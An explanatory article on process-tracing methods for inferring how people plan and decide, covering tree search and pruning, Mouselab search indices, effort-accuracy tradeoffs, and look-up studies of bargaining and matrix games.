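# Process-tracing methods for inferring which planning strategy a person uses

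## Why choices alone do not show how a person planned

In process-tracing methods, a researcher records what someone does while deciding (which boxes they click, where they look, what they say aloud) and treats the record as evidence of how they reached their choice. Psychologists have used these methods to study one-off choices, such as picking an apartment from a list, and planning, where a person thinks several steps ahead before making the first move.

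Researchers cannot observe planning directly. Most therefore build a model of how people might plan and test how well it predicts their choices, as Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues note in their 2026 review, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*. However, very different planning strategies can lead to the same choice.

### Planning as search through a tree

A driver is planning a day out in two stages. The coast road is worth −4 points because of its tolls, and the hill road is worth 3 points for the view. The coast road leads to a harbour worth 12 points or a beach worth 1. The hill road leads to a village worth 2 points or a lake worth −1. The four routes therefore total 8 points (harbour), −3 (beach), 5 (village) and 2 (lake).

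This problem can be drawn as a tree that branches at every decision. Each place is a *state*, a situation the driver can be in. Each road is an *action*, and each gain or loss is a *reward*. Planning is a search through the tree, in which the driver imagines some of the possible futures, works out what rewards they would bring, and picks a route.

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, write it as ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T gives the probability of each next state after an action, and R gives the reward. γ is a discount rate, at least 0 and below 1, that shrinks rewards more the later they come. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how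 the person got there. In the driving example, every road leads where the map shows, and the totals above omit discounting.

A planner who considers everything scores an action by its immediate reward plus the best that can follow:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The coast road scores −4 + 12 = 8 and the hill road 3 + 2 = 5, so this planner takes the coast road.

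The calculation is trivial with seven places, but it grows quickly as steps are added. K options at each of N steps give K^N possible sequences, so two options over eight steps already make 256. People cannot check every sequence in a problem of realistic size, so they have to be selective about where they look.

### Operations, strategies and stopping rules

Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies*, break planning into steps called *planning operations*. In each operation, the person considers what one possible future state would bring. A *planning strategy* is a rule for choosing the next operation, given what the person knows so far, and it includes a *stopping rule* for when to stop planning and act. The paper uses a road trip to illustrate how a person's strategy can change while the operations stay the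 same. On a first trip, someone might imagine a nearby stop, then the next stop after it, and so on outwards. By the tenth trip, the same person might start with the most attractive distant destinations and work out a road that reaches them.

Computer scientists have names for several search orders. *Breadth-first search* looks at everything one step away, then everything two steps away. *Depth-first search* follows one route to its end before considering another. *Best-first search* always extends the partial route that looks most valuable so far. With this order, our driver would look beyond the hill road first after seeing the toll and the view.

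Other terms describe ways to limit planning. A *depth limit* is a fixed maximum number of steps that the person looks ahead, and planning with a limit of one is called *myopic*. *Pruning* means dropping a branch after finding something bad on it, so a driver who prunes at the toll never considers the harbour beyond it. *Satisficing* means ending the search as soon as some route is good enough.

### From scores to choices

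People do not always take the option they rate highest. Most models allow for this with the *softmax rule*, which makes options with higher scores exponentially more likely:

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(b))

V(a) is the score of option a, the sum runs over all the options b, and β sets the amount of noise. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option is chosen almost every time. The driver's four routes score 8, 5, 2 and −3, so at β = 0.5 their probabilities are about 78%, 17%, 4% and 0.3%. At β = 0.1 the best route's probability falls to 38%. So a driver who considers everything but chooses with β = 0.5 still ends up in the village about one day in six.

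### One route, many searches

Suppose we see the driver take the hill road to the village. Noise could explain this choice. The table lists some other explanations and the scores each would produce.

| What the driver does | Coast, then harbour | Hills, then village |
|---|---|---|
| Considers everything | −4 + 12 = 8 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Prunes at the toll | −4 | 5 |
| Counts second-stage rewards at half | −4 + 6 = 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
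| Counts losses double | −8 + 12 = 4 | 5 |
| Searches best-first, stops at the first route worth 5 | not completed | 5 |
| Values the harbour at only 8 | −4 + 8 = 4 | 5 |

Every row except the first ends in the village. More choices help if the experimenter picks the right problems. If the harbour is raised to 20 points, the drivers who discount or double their losses switch to the coast, while the one who prunes and the one who stops early still choose the hills. If the harbour stays at 12 but the toll is removed, the one who prunes switches too. A good experiment consists largely of problems like these, where the rival explanations predict different choices.

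Choices alone reveal little about planning because there are far more ways to plan than routes to choose. Even in this tiny tree, if the driver can only look outwards from places already considered and may stop at any point, there are 225 ways to look ahead but only four routes. In a 17-state task in which people click on locations to see their rewards before moving, there are 8 possible routes and over 2.7 billion orders in which a person can explore the tree. One choice among eight routes provides at most 3 bits of information, while identifying one of 2.7 billion orders requires about 31. Researchers rarely need the exact order, and they can pool many trials, but the gap is still very large.

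### Pruning as a test case

The best-known attempt to infer planning from choices is *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012). Forty-six volunteers first learned where each of two keys took them from each of six states. Every move then won or lost money. On each round, volunteers saw a starting state and a required number of moves, from two to eight, and their aim was to earn as much as possible over the whole sequence. A move could win 20 or 140 pence or lose 20 pence, and a few moves lost a larger amount, which was 70, 100 or 140 pence depending on the volunteer's group.

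People often had to take a large loss to reach a 140-pence gain. In the group whose large loss was 140 pence, an equally good sequence always avoided that loss, so pruning cost them nothing. Pruning cost the other two groups money, and it cost the most in the group whose large loss was only 70 pence.

Volunteers tended to avoid large losses, even when the best sequence included one. This could reflect pruning, a general failure to look far ahead, or a habit of giving losses too much weight. Overweighting losses can produce exactly the same choices as pruning. If a loss of 100 is followed by a gain of 140, someone who never looks past the loss values the pair at −100, and so does someone who considers both but treats the loss as −240, since −240 + 140 = −100.

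Huys and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a series of models to the same choices. The simplest was the full look-ahead formula given above. The next added a probability k of giving up the search at each step:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + (1 − k) · max Q(s′, a′)

Using a single k for all moves is ordinary discounting. The pruning model has two values of k, one for moves with a large loss and one for all other moves. If k is 0.5 after a loss of 70, a later gain of 140 counts as only 70, so a sequence that earns 70 in total is valued at 0.

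The full look-ahead model gave the higher score to the key the volunteer pressed 77% of the time. The best model, which combined pruning with a learned attraction to states that had previously led to high rewards, did so 91% of the time. These figures come from choices that were also used to fit the models, so 91% is not a forecast for new data. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated probability of stopping the look-ahead was higher after a large loss than elsewhere, and it was no lower in the groups where pruning was costly. Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is closer to a reflex than to a calculated saving of effort.

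The researchers also let the models weight each gain and loss freely. The fitted weights suggested that volunteers treated the largest loss as about 1.4 times as heavy as an equal gain, but adding pruning to these models still improved the fit. Adding free weights to the best model did not improve its fit.

I find the case for pruning over these particular rivals fairly strong, but the details have moved around.

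Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, gave the task, with the 140-pence loss, to 61 people, about half of them with depression. They analysed the choices in much the same way as the earlier study, and pruning was again part of the winning model. This time, though, the model also included separate weights for gains and losses, and it left out the learned pull.

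Callaway, Yu and Mattar (2024) raise a more general objection in *Revealing human planning strategies with eye tracking*, using the pruning study as their example. They point out that model comparison can only support one theory relative to another. Pruning did better than the alternatives the researchers had thought of, but the comparison could not have identified a strategy they had not thought of. Model comparison can also fail to separate the theories it does include. According to *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies*, when early mathematical models were used to study one-step decisions, conflicting accounts sometimes fitted the same data equally well.

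### Why this matters for learning preferences

In the last row of the table, the driver cares less about the harbour, which is a difference in preferences, not planning. Anyone who wants to learn preferences from choices has to distinguish this row from the others, which requires an *observation model*, an assumption about how probable each behaviour is given what the person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning, a standard technique for inferring rewards from behaviour, usually assumes that people choose optimally apart from some noise. Banerjee and colleagues call that assumption false in fundamental ways, but grant that it has made general and scalable algorithms possible. If a driver prunes at the toll and so never considers the harbour, the assumption would lead to an underestimate of how much the driver values it.

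### Looking as evidence of thinking

Process tracing records more than the choice. In the driver example, theṣdriver might have to click on the harbour to see its 12 points. If the driver goes to the village without clicking, doubled losses no longer explain the choice, because a person who adds up the whole coast route has to look at all of it. A *search record* is the ordered list of what someone inspected on one trial and what each item revealed.

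Process-tracing methods assume that what a person inspects reflects what they consider. Eye-tracking researchers call this the eye-mind assumption. Jain and colleagues make the equivalent assumption about mouse clicks. They design their tasks so that each planning operation requires a particular click, then treat that click as a sign that the operation took place.

The assumption can fail in two ways. First, people can think about things without looking at them. *Visual Attention and Strategic Sophistication in the Strategic Environment Effect* lists attention away from the point of gaze and reasoning from memory among the processes that leave no trace in eye-tracking data. *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice* notes that some studies of games have had to assume that players look at a payoff again rather than remember it. Second, people can look at something without thinking much about it.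 A longer gaze may mean harder mental work, but *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* warns that a viewer may also look longer at the flowers in a picture simply because they like them.

Hiding information until someone clicks on it partly closes this gap, because people cannot take a specific reward into account before they see it. But they may not use what they uncover. Hiding information may also cause *reactivity*, in which the method of observation changes how people decide. Callaway and colleagues think this is likely in planning tasks that require clicks, and suspect that people plan differently when they do not have to click.

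## Mouselab: opening cells in a table of options

John Payne's 1976 information board was a table of options and attributes, with a card in an envelope for each cell. As Yıldırım explains, a participant who wanted to know one attribute of one option had to open the envelope, read the card and put it back. The order in which the participant opened the envelopes was their search record.

*Mouselab* puts the board on a computer screen. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) describes an early version for the IBM personal computer. Each cell is a closed box that opens when the cursor enters it and shuts when the cursor leaves, so people see only one value at a time. The program logs which boxes they open, in what order and for how long. Eric Johnson and Martijn Willemsen later wrote MouselabWEB, a version for web browsers (announced in Decision Science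 News).

Mouselab suits one-shot choices, where picking an option ends the problem. Mouselab-MDP, a later extension, hides rewards along a route instead.

### Five strategies and the records they leave

Suppose someone is choosing between four flats. Each flat has a score from 0 to 10 on each attribute, and higher is better, so a flat with a rent score of 9 is cheap. The top row of the table shows how important each attribute is. All the numbers start out hidden.

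| | Rent | Commute | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Flat A | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Flat B | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Flat C | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Flat D | 8 | 4 | 8 |

With *weighted adding*, the person multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Flat D ranks first with 5×8 + 3×4 + 2×8 = 68, ahead of A (65), C (60) and B (58). With *equal weights*, the person ignores the top row and adds the raw scores, which puts A first with 22.

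The other three strategies use less information. In *lexicographic choice*, the person takes the option with the best score on the most important attribute and looks at the next attribute only to break a tie. Here that option is C, the cheapest flat. In *elimination by aspects*, the person drops every option that scores below a cutoff on the most important attribute, then does the same for the next attribute, until one option is left. A cutoff of 5 eliminates A on rent, then C and D on commute. A person who is *satisficing* considers one option at a time, rejects it at the first score below the cutoff, and takes the first option with no score below it. Here they reject A on rent and take B.

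| Strategy | Opens the weights? | Flat cells opened, in order | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | Yes | All of A, then all of B, C and D (12 cells) | D |
| Equal weights | No | All of A, then all of B, C and D (12 cells) | A |
| Lexicographic | Yes | Rent for A, B, C, D (4 cells) | C |
| Elimination by aspects | Yes | Rent for A, B, C, D; commute for B, C, D (7 cells) | B |
| Satisficing | No | Rent for A; rent, commute and light for B (4 cells) | B |

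Elimination by aspects and satisficing both lead to B, so the choice doesn't show which one a person used, but the search records can. Real records are messier than these. People reopen boxes whose contents they have forgotten, and someone using weighted adding could read down the columns and keep four running totals.

### One number for the direction of search

Researchers often reduce a search record to an index from Payne's 1976 study. An *option-wise* move goes to another attribute of the same option, and an *attribute-wise* move goes to the same attribute of another option. The index is

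(option-wise moves − attribute-wise moves) / (option-wise moves + attribute-wise moves)

The search index runs from −1, for purely attribute-wise search, to +1, for purely option-wise search. Someone who makes 12 option-wise moves and 4 attribute-wise moves scores (12 − 4)/16 = 0.5. Diagonal moves, which change both option and attribute, don't count.

In the flat example, weighted adding gives an index of 1, because all three moves between flats are diagonal. If the person instead reads in a zigzag, going straight from A's light score to B's, the three moves between flats count as attribute-wise and the index drops to (8 − 3)/11 = 0.45, although the strategy is the same. Satisficing gives 0.33. If the first three flats had all failed on rent, the satisficer's search would have started the same way as a lexicographic search.

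Böckenholt and Hynan (1994), in *Caveats on a process-tracing measure and a remedy*, raised a more basic problem by working out what the index does when people search at random. Take a table with n options and m attributes. From any cell, m − 1 other cells belong to the same option and n − 1 belong to the same attribute. A person who moves at random therefore makes option-wise and attribute-wise moves in the ratio (m − 1) to (n − 1), and the expected index is

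(m − n) / (m + n − 2)

If a person opens cells at random, the expected search index is zero only when the table has as many options as attributes. With 2 options and 6 attributes, it is 4/6, or 0.67, so a person with no strategy appears to search strongly option-wise.

Their remedy is an index that measures how far a search departs from random search, in standard deviations:

z = √N · [(nm/N)(o − a) − (m − n)] / √[n²(m − 1) + m²(n − 1)]

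Here o and a are the numbers of option-wise and attribute-wise moves, and N is the total number of moves, including diagonal ones. Suppose the person with 12 option-wise and 4 attribute-wise moves also made 4 diagonal moves, so N is 20. In a table with 4 options and 4 attributes, z is about 2.9, which would be unusual for random search. In a table with 2 options and 6 attributes, the same moves give a z of about 0.5, which would not be unusual for random search.

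The corrected index also has a drawback. For a fixed mix of moves, it grows with the square root of N, so someone who makes twice as many moves scores about 1.4 times as high. Payne and Bettman (1994) replied to the criticism in the same journal issue, in *The costs and benefits of alternative measures of search behavior*.

Even in a square table, one trial is weak evidence of a person's strategy. Ettlin, Bröder and Henninger (2014) simulated 100,000 random searches of a table with four options and four attributes in *A new task format for investigating information search and organization*. The average index was zero, as expected, but at least a quarter of the searches scored 0.33 or higher.

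Ettlin and colleagues cite evidence that people search more by attribute when the table lists attributes in rows rather than columns, probably because people are used to reading across. If an experiment always puts options in rows, its measure of search strategy may partly reflect reading habits.

### Trading accuracy for effort

To explain why people would use a strategy that ignores most of the table, Payne and colleagues propose that strategies differ in how much effort they take and how good the resulting choices are, and that people consider both when picking one. They tested this idea with a simulation and two experiments in a 1986 report, which they revised for a journal in 1988.

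The simulation builds on Johnson and Payne's *Effort and Accuracy in Choice* (1985), which broke strategies into elementary operations such as reading a value, comparing two values, adding, multiplying and eliminating an option. The number of operations is the measure of effort. The measure of accuracy is

(value of the chosen option − average value of a random choice) / (best value − average value of a random choice)

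where weighted adding supplies the values. In the flat example, the best value is 68 and a random choice is worth 62.75 on average. Equal weights lead to flat A, which scores (65 − 62.75)/(68 − 62.75) = 0.43. Flat B scores −0.90, so both strategies that lead to it do worse here than picking at random.

Payne and colleagues ran ten strategies on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions. The problems had 2, 5 or 8 options and 2, 5 or 8 attributes, and the weights were either similar or very unequal. In some conditions they removed *dominated* options, meaning those for which another option was at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. They simulated time pressure by cutting a strategy off after 50, 100 or 150 operations. The table shows results for problems that could include dominated options.

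| Strategy | Operations, no limit | Accuracy, similar weights | Accuracy, unequal weights | Accuracy, unequal weights, 50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 160 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Equal weights | 85 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Lexicographic | 60 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Elimination by aspects | about 87 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Satisficing | 49 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

When one attribute matters far more than the rest, lexicographic choice achieves 90% of the possible improvement over random choice with under 40% of the operations. When the weights are similar, equal weighting does better. Weighted adding is by definition perfectly accurate when the number of operations is unlimited, but it does badly under a tight limit. With eight options and eight attributes it needs about 400 operations, so a cutoff at 50 leaves most of the options unexamined. Elimination by aspects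 stays fairly accurate under a tight limit because it starts by comparing all the options on one attribute.

These figures depend a lot on how the simulations are set up. Without dominated options, the accuracy of satisficing drops to between 0.03 and 0.07. Elimination by aspects averages about 0.65 here but only about 0.30 in the 1985 simulations, where the simulated chooser did not start with the most important attribute. The effort measure also counts a multiplication as no harder than reading a number, which Payne and colleagues acknowledge is an oversimplification.

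### What people did under time pressure

If people choose strategies in this way, their search should become more attribute-wise when the weights are unequal and when time is short. Payne and colleagues tested both predictions with 16 students at Duke University. Each problem offered four gambles with the same four possible outcomes, and payoffs ran from 1 cent to $9.99. The probabilities of the outcomes served as the weights and appeared in a row of boxes above the payoffs. Each student made 40 choices, half with similar probabilities and half with very unequal ones. Half the choices had a 15-second time limit, and the rest had none. People in pilot studies had taken about 50 seconds without a limit.

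A second experiment gave ten other students the same task with a 25-second limit.

| | First group, no limit | First group, 15 seconds | Second group, no limit | Second group, 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Time spent on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Search index | −0.22 | −0.28 | about 0 | about 0 |

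Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and change strategy only if that isn't enough.

The evidence that students sped up is strong, but the evidence that they changed strategy is much weaker. The index moved by only 0.06 under the 15-second limit, with a p-value of just under 0.06. The test also seems to treat the 640 choices as its units rather than the 16 students, which probably makes the result look stronger than it is. Without a time limit, the two groups differed by about 0.22 on the same task, several times the effect of the deadline. The one other sign of a change in strategy was that students in the first group spread their time less evenly across attributes when rushed.

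The effect of unequal probabilities is far more convincing. They lowered the index by 0.25 in both groups, from −0.12 to −0.37 in the first and from 0.12 to −0.13 in the second. In the simulation, unequal probabilities change how accurate each strategy is but barely change how many operations it takes, so the students seem to have responded to accuracy as well as effort.

These shifts in the index are more useful here than its absolute level. If the index includes moves to and from the row of probabilities, that row acts like a fifth option, and random search has an expected index of −0.14.

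The students also got better at choosing quickly. In the first half of the experiment, the 15-second limit cut their accuracy from 0.63 to 0.33. In the second half, they scored 0.61 without the limit and 0.63 with it. *When time is money* extended the approach to problems where delay itself is costly. Lexicographic choice did very well in the paper's simulations. People generally, but not always, adapted in the right direction.

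### How much Mouselab changes the decision

Payne and colleagues thought that using a mouse slowed looking only slightly. Using Fitts's law, a standard formula for the time it takes to point at a target, they calculated that moving between boxes takes less than a tenth of a second. On this view, people in Mouselab spend their time deciding where to look, much as they would without the boxes.

In 1996, Gerald Lohse and Eric Johnson tested this by comparing Mouselab with an eye tracker on choices between apartments and between gambles. Ten measures differed between the methods, including what people chose. The difference in choices is clear evidence of reactivity. People also took longer to get information with Mouselab and tended to search more systematically.

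In a sharper criticism in 2008, Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch suggested that people fall back on simple strategies when rushed because opening boxes takes time. Many experiments had found this pattern, and researchers had taken it as a sign of limited mental capacity. When Glöckner and Betsch put all the information in plain view, people very quickly made choices that matched weighted adding. They concluded that people can combine many pieces of information automatically, as long as the experiment doesn't slow down their search.

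Payne and colleagues' numbers make this criticism plausible. Their screen had 20 boxes. Without a time limit, students opened boxes 35 times per problem, so they looked at many of them more than once. With a 15-second limit, they opened boxes fewer than 17 times and had one open for only about 8 seconds in total. The deadline removed nearly all the second looks, which would have taken only a glance on an open display.

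Other research suggests that people search differently when looking takes more effort. Ettlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people copied a pattern of blocks, repeatedly looking back at the original. When the experimenters moved the parts of the display further apart, people looked back less and relied more on memory. In another study, 94% of people with scratch paper used a strategy of evaluating each option as a whole, compared with 40% of those who could not take notes.

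Two points count in Mouselab's defence. First, choices that match weighted adding don't prove that people did any weighted adding, and an open display makes this harder to check because it doesn't record what people looked at unless the researcher also tracks their eyes. Second, the criticism applies mainly to time pressure. The effect of unequal probabilities also appeared when students had no time limit, and they had to open boxes in both conditions, so the time and effort of opening a box can't easily explain the difference.

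A compromise is to keep the cells hidden but open each one when the person's gaze lands on it. This removes the hand movement and still lets the researcher see which values the person has seen, but the person can't take in the whole table at a glance.

### Combining choices with search

Some researchers identify a person's strategy from their choices alone, by finding the strategy that best matches those choices. Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer turned this into a statistical method that assumes a person follows one strategy throughout but makes mistakes at a constant rate.

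Suppose someone chooses between two options 20 times. Weighted adding predicts 18 of the choices and lexicographic choice predicts 13. The best-fitting error rates are 2/20 = 0.1 and 7/20 = 0.35, so the likelihoods are

weighted adding: 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²

lexicographic: 0.65¹³ × 0.35⁷

The first is about 630 times the second. Pure guessing has a likelihood of 0.5²⁰, slightly lower than that of lexicographic choice. The calculation needs no hidden boxes, so it works on an open display and avoids the reactivity of Mouselab. However, like the model comparisons in the pruning studies, it can miss strategies that nobody listed and fail to distinguish those that predict the same choices.

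Search data help with both problems. Ettlin and colleagues told some people to use equal weights and others to use *take-the-best*, a form of lexicographic choice for judging which option is best on a factual criterion. The two strategies predicted the same choice on half the 40 problems, but search separated the groups clearly, with a median index of 0.67 for equal weights and −0.84 for take-the-best.

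This was a fairly easy test, because the instructions for take-the-best spelled out the order of search and the researchers had excluded four people who performed poorly or did not follow the instructions. Even so, people using equal weights opened 10.9 of the 16 cells on average, when they should have opened nearly all of them. Some of this skipping was sensible, since there is no need to check the last cell of an option that can no longer win. A researcher who required a complete search as evidence of equal weights would have misclassified these people.

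Choices can in turn distinguish strategies that produce the same search. If the weights are printed on the screen, someone choosing a flat by weighted adding and someone using equal weights can open the same 12 cells in the same order, but the first takes flat D and the second takes flat A.

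## Looking up payoffs in bargaining and matrix games

In a game, the outcome depends partly on someone else's choices, so a player who plans ahead has to predict what the other person will do. In the early 1990s, economists began using Mouselab to study these predictions by hiding a game's payoffs and recording which ones players opened before deciding.

### Bargaining over a shrinking sum

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, asked pairs of people to divide a sum of money that started at about $5.00. Player 1 offered player 2 a share, and the game ended if player 2 accepted. If player 2 refused, the sum shrank to about $2.50 and player 2 made an offer. If player 1 refused that offer, the sum shrank to about $1.25 and player 1 made a final offer. If player 2 refused that too, both got nothing.

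The textbook way to solve this game is *backward induction*, which means solving the last round first and then working back to the start. This solution assumes that both players want as much money as possible for themselves and expect each other to reason the same way.

1. In round 3, player 2 gets nothing by refusing, so player 1 can keep almost all of the $1.25.
2. In round 2, player 1 will refuse anything below the $1.25 available by waiting. Player 2 therefore offers $1.25 and keeps the other $1.25.
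3. In round 1, player 2 will refuse anything below that $1.25. Player 1 therefore offers $1.25 and keeps $3.75.

Camerer, Johnson and colleagues (1993) give this solution for the same sums in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*. Economists call it the *subgame-perfect equilibrium* because each player's plan is the best reply to the other's from every point in the game onwards.

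The average offer was $2.11, much closer to an even split of $2.50. People may have cared about fairness, expected their partner to turn down an unfair offer, or not looked far enough ahead. It's impossible to tell which from the offers alone. A selfish player 1 who looks only one round ahead would treat round 2 as the end of the game, when player 2 could keep almost all of the $2.50 then available. This player 1 would have to offer about $2.50 straight away, which is also what someone who simply wants an even split would offer.

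### Which sums the players opened

Johnson and colleagues hid the three sums in boxes and varied them slightly from game to game, so players had to look them up each time. Someone using backward induction would open the round 3 box first, then move between rounds 3 and 2, then between rounds 2 and 1. Crawford (2006), in *Look-Ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul*, points out that this pattern largely holds whatever the player's preferences. Even a player who cares about fairness needs the later sums to work out what would happen after a refusal.

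Players without instruction did almost the opposite. According to Crawford, they spent 60–75% of their looking time on the first sum, 20–30% on the second and only 5–10% on the third, and they mostly moved forwards. About 19% never opened the second box and 10% never opened the third. These players can't have reached their offers by backward induction, regardless of how much they cared about fairness.

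However, a player who has already decided to split the money evenly has no reason to open the later boxes, so a missing look-up shows that the player didn't use backward induction but not why. Johnson and colleagues therefore had some people bargain with a computer and told them it would play the equilibrium strategy. Few people would worry about being fair to a computer, so if fairness were the whole explanation, offers should have fallen to $1.25. After a few games, the researchers taught the same people backward induction without telling them which boxes to open.

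| Who made the offer, and to whom | Average offer | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained player, to another person | $2.11 | Mostly forwards |
| Untrained player, to a computer | $1.84 | Slightly closer to backward induction |
| Trained player, to a computer | $1.22 | Close to backward induction |

Replacing the person with a computer removed 27 cents of the 86-cent gap between $2.11 and $1.25, and instruction removed the rest. Johnson and colleagues concluded that limited computation explained most of the gap and fairness some of it. Crawford (2015), in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, interprets the same experiment as showing a roughly even split between the two.

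The exact shares are hard to determine. Playing a computer also removes any doubt about what the opponent will do, so some of the 27 cents may have nothing to do with fairness. The instruction may also have told players which answer the experimenters wanted. When trained players later bargained with untrained ones, knowing the method didn't bring offers down to the $1.25 equilibrium. Offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. The search and offer data together are still strong evidence that limited look-ahead matters, because fairness alone can't explain an offer of $1.84 to a computer.

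The link between search and offers was much weaker within the untrained group. Players who opened the later boxes more often, or moved backwards more often, were only slightly more likely to make or accept offers nearer the equilibrium.

A well-designed set of games can reveal the same failure without search data. Crawford (2001), in *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory*, describes a bargaining experiment by Binmore, McCarthy and colleagues in which people made less aggressive offers in the second stage of a two-stage game than in an equivalent one-stage game. People who cared only about how much each person ends up with would make the same offer in both.

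The sums in Johnson and colleagues' experiment were small, so players may not have thought looking ahead was worth the effort. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (2022; journal version March 2026), Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues study much larger stakes, using over 40 years of data from the American game show *The Price Is Right*. Contestants play one after another, and backward induction gives the best strategy. But the data include only contestants' choices, with no record of their search to help explain their mistakes.

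### Defining players by what they need to see

In a *matrix game*, two people choose at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs for each combination of choices. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta used 18 of these games in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* (2000; journal version 2001). Here is one, from the point of view of the player who chooses the row.

| | Partner picks left | Partner picks right |
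|---|---|---|
| You pick top | You 75, partner 51 | You 42, partner 27 |
| You pick bottom | You 48, partner 80 | You 89, partner 68 |

Your partner does better by choosing left whichever row you pick, getting 51 rather than 27 in one row and 80 rather than 68 in the other. If you notice this, top is your better choice, because it gives you 75 rather than 48. If you look only at your own payoffs, bottom seems better because it averages 68.5, compared with 58.5 for top.

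Costa-Gomes and colleagues defined nine *types*, each with its own rule for choosing. In the table below, an option is *dominated* if another option pays more whatever the other player does.

| Type | Rule | Choice | Payoffs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Treat the partner's options as equally likely | Bottom | Your own four |
| Optimistic | Go for your highest possible payoff | Bottom | 75, 42, 89 |
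| Pessimistic | Pick the option with the better worst case | Bottom | 42, 48, 89 |
| Altruistic | Go for the highest combined payoff | Bottom | All eight |
| L2 | Make the best reply to a naive partner | Top | Partner's four, 75, 48 |
| D1 | Rule out the partner's dominated options, then treat the rest as equally likely | Top | Partner's four, 75, 48 |
| Equilibrium | Play your part of the equilibrium | Top | Partner's four, 75, 48 |
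| Sophisticated | Make the best reply to how people actually choose | Top | All eight |

The ninth type, D2, rules out dominated options in two rounds instead of one. The researchers specified six of the types before the experiment. They added L2, D1 and D2 later, at reviewers' suggestion, because an earlier analysis of the same data had seemed to show mostly sophisticated players.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues made two assumptions about how each type searches. *Occurrence* means the player opens every payoff the type's rule needs. *Adjacency* means that when the rule compares two payoffs, the player at some point opens one directly after the other.

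Consecutive lookups can distinguish types that make the same choice. Suppose someone opens 51, 80, 27, 68, 75 and 48, in that order. They have averaged the partner's payoffs for left and then for right, as an L2 player might do to predict a naive partner. A D1 player would compare 51 with 27 and 80 with 68 to check for a dominated option, but this person didn't open either pair consecutively. Someone who opens only 75, 42, 48 and 89 could be naive, but can't be following any of the rules that predict the partner's choice.

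### Classifying 45 players

The main group was 45 University of Arizona students who had not studied game theory. They faced a different partner in most games and got no feedback until the end, which left them little chance to learn. Each was paid for one randomly drawn game at 40 cents a point. In another group, 27 students played with all the payoffs visible. A third group learned to find equilibria and earned money for identifying them correctly. Of the 32 recruits for this group, 15 passed the test after training, and the analysis covers 12 of them.

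To classify players, Costa-Gomes and colleagues assumed that each person keeps to one type but makes mistakes. They sorted each person's search in each game into four categories. In one category, the person missed a payoff that the type needs. The other three were for people who opened all the necessary payoffs, and reflected whether they made few, some or most of the necessary comparisons. If a type-k player's search falls into category j with probability ζ, and the error rate in that category is ε, the probability of seeing that search together with the type's choice is

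ζ × [1 − (c − 1)ε / c]

Here c is the number of options. The term (c − 1)/c appears because a player who makes an error picks at random and may still choose the right option. For naive players, the estimates for the highest search category are ζ = 0.95 and ε = 0.50, so in a game with two options the probability is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. Multiplying such probabilities across the 18 games measures how well each type fits a person.

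Costa-Gomes and colleagues also tried a more cautious version that leaves out ζ, so look-ups affect only how much weight a choice gets as evidence for a type.

| Type | Choices alone | Cautious use of look-ups | Choices and look-ups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 24%, including optimistic | 23% | 45% |
| Optimistic | (see above) | 0% | 2% |
| L2 | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| D1 | 18% | 20% | 0% |
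| All others | 9% | 14% | 9% |

Naive and optimistic players make the same choice in all 18 games, so only their look-ups can tell them apart. Of the 11 people whose choices fitted both types, the full analysis classed 10 as naive and one as optimistic. It also moved 16 of the other players to a different type, 10 of them to naive. The number of people it could assign to one type with at least 90% probability rose from 38 to 43.

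More confident classifications are not necessarily more accurate, though. The cautious version barely changes the shares of naive and D1 players, so the big shift towards naive depends on the stronger assumptions about search. In games with two options, the estimated naive player makes the naive choice about 86% of the time when the estimate is based on choices alone, but about 75% of the time in the full analysis. Some people reclassified as naive evidently searched like naive players but didn't choose quite like them.

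The statistical link between search and choice was also weak. If look-ups reveal how people think, players should make fewer errors when their search fits their type. In the cautious version, the estimates mostly fit this prediction, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues could not rule out that error rates were unrelated to search (p = 0.20, or 0.015 if they had excluded in advance the types that nobody seemed to use). In the full version, p was 0.99. They concluded that naive and L2 players together made up 65–90% of the group and D1 players up to 20%, depending on how much one trusts the model of search.

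### Looking without using, and using without looking

A player can open a payoff and then ignore it. Most players opened nearly all the payoffs that most types need, so Occurrence on its own did little to separate the types, and it is more useful for ruling types out. To reduce accidental look-ups, Costa-Gomes and colleagues made players click to open a box and click again to close it. In trials where boxes opened whenever the cursor passed over them, people sometimes opened boxes 100 or more times in a game with eight payoffs.

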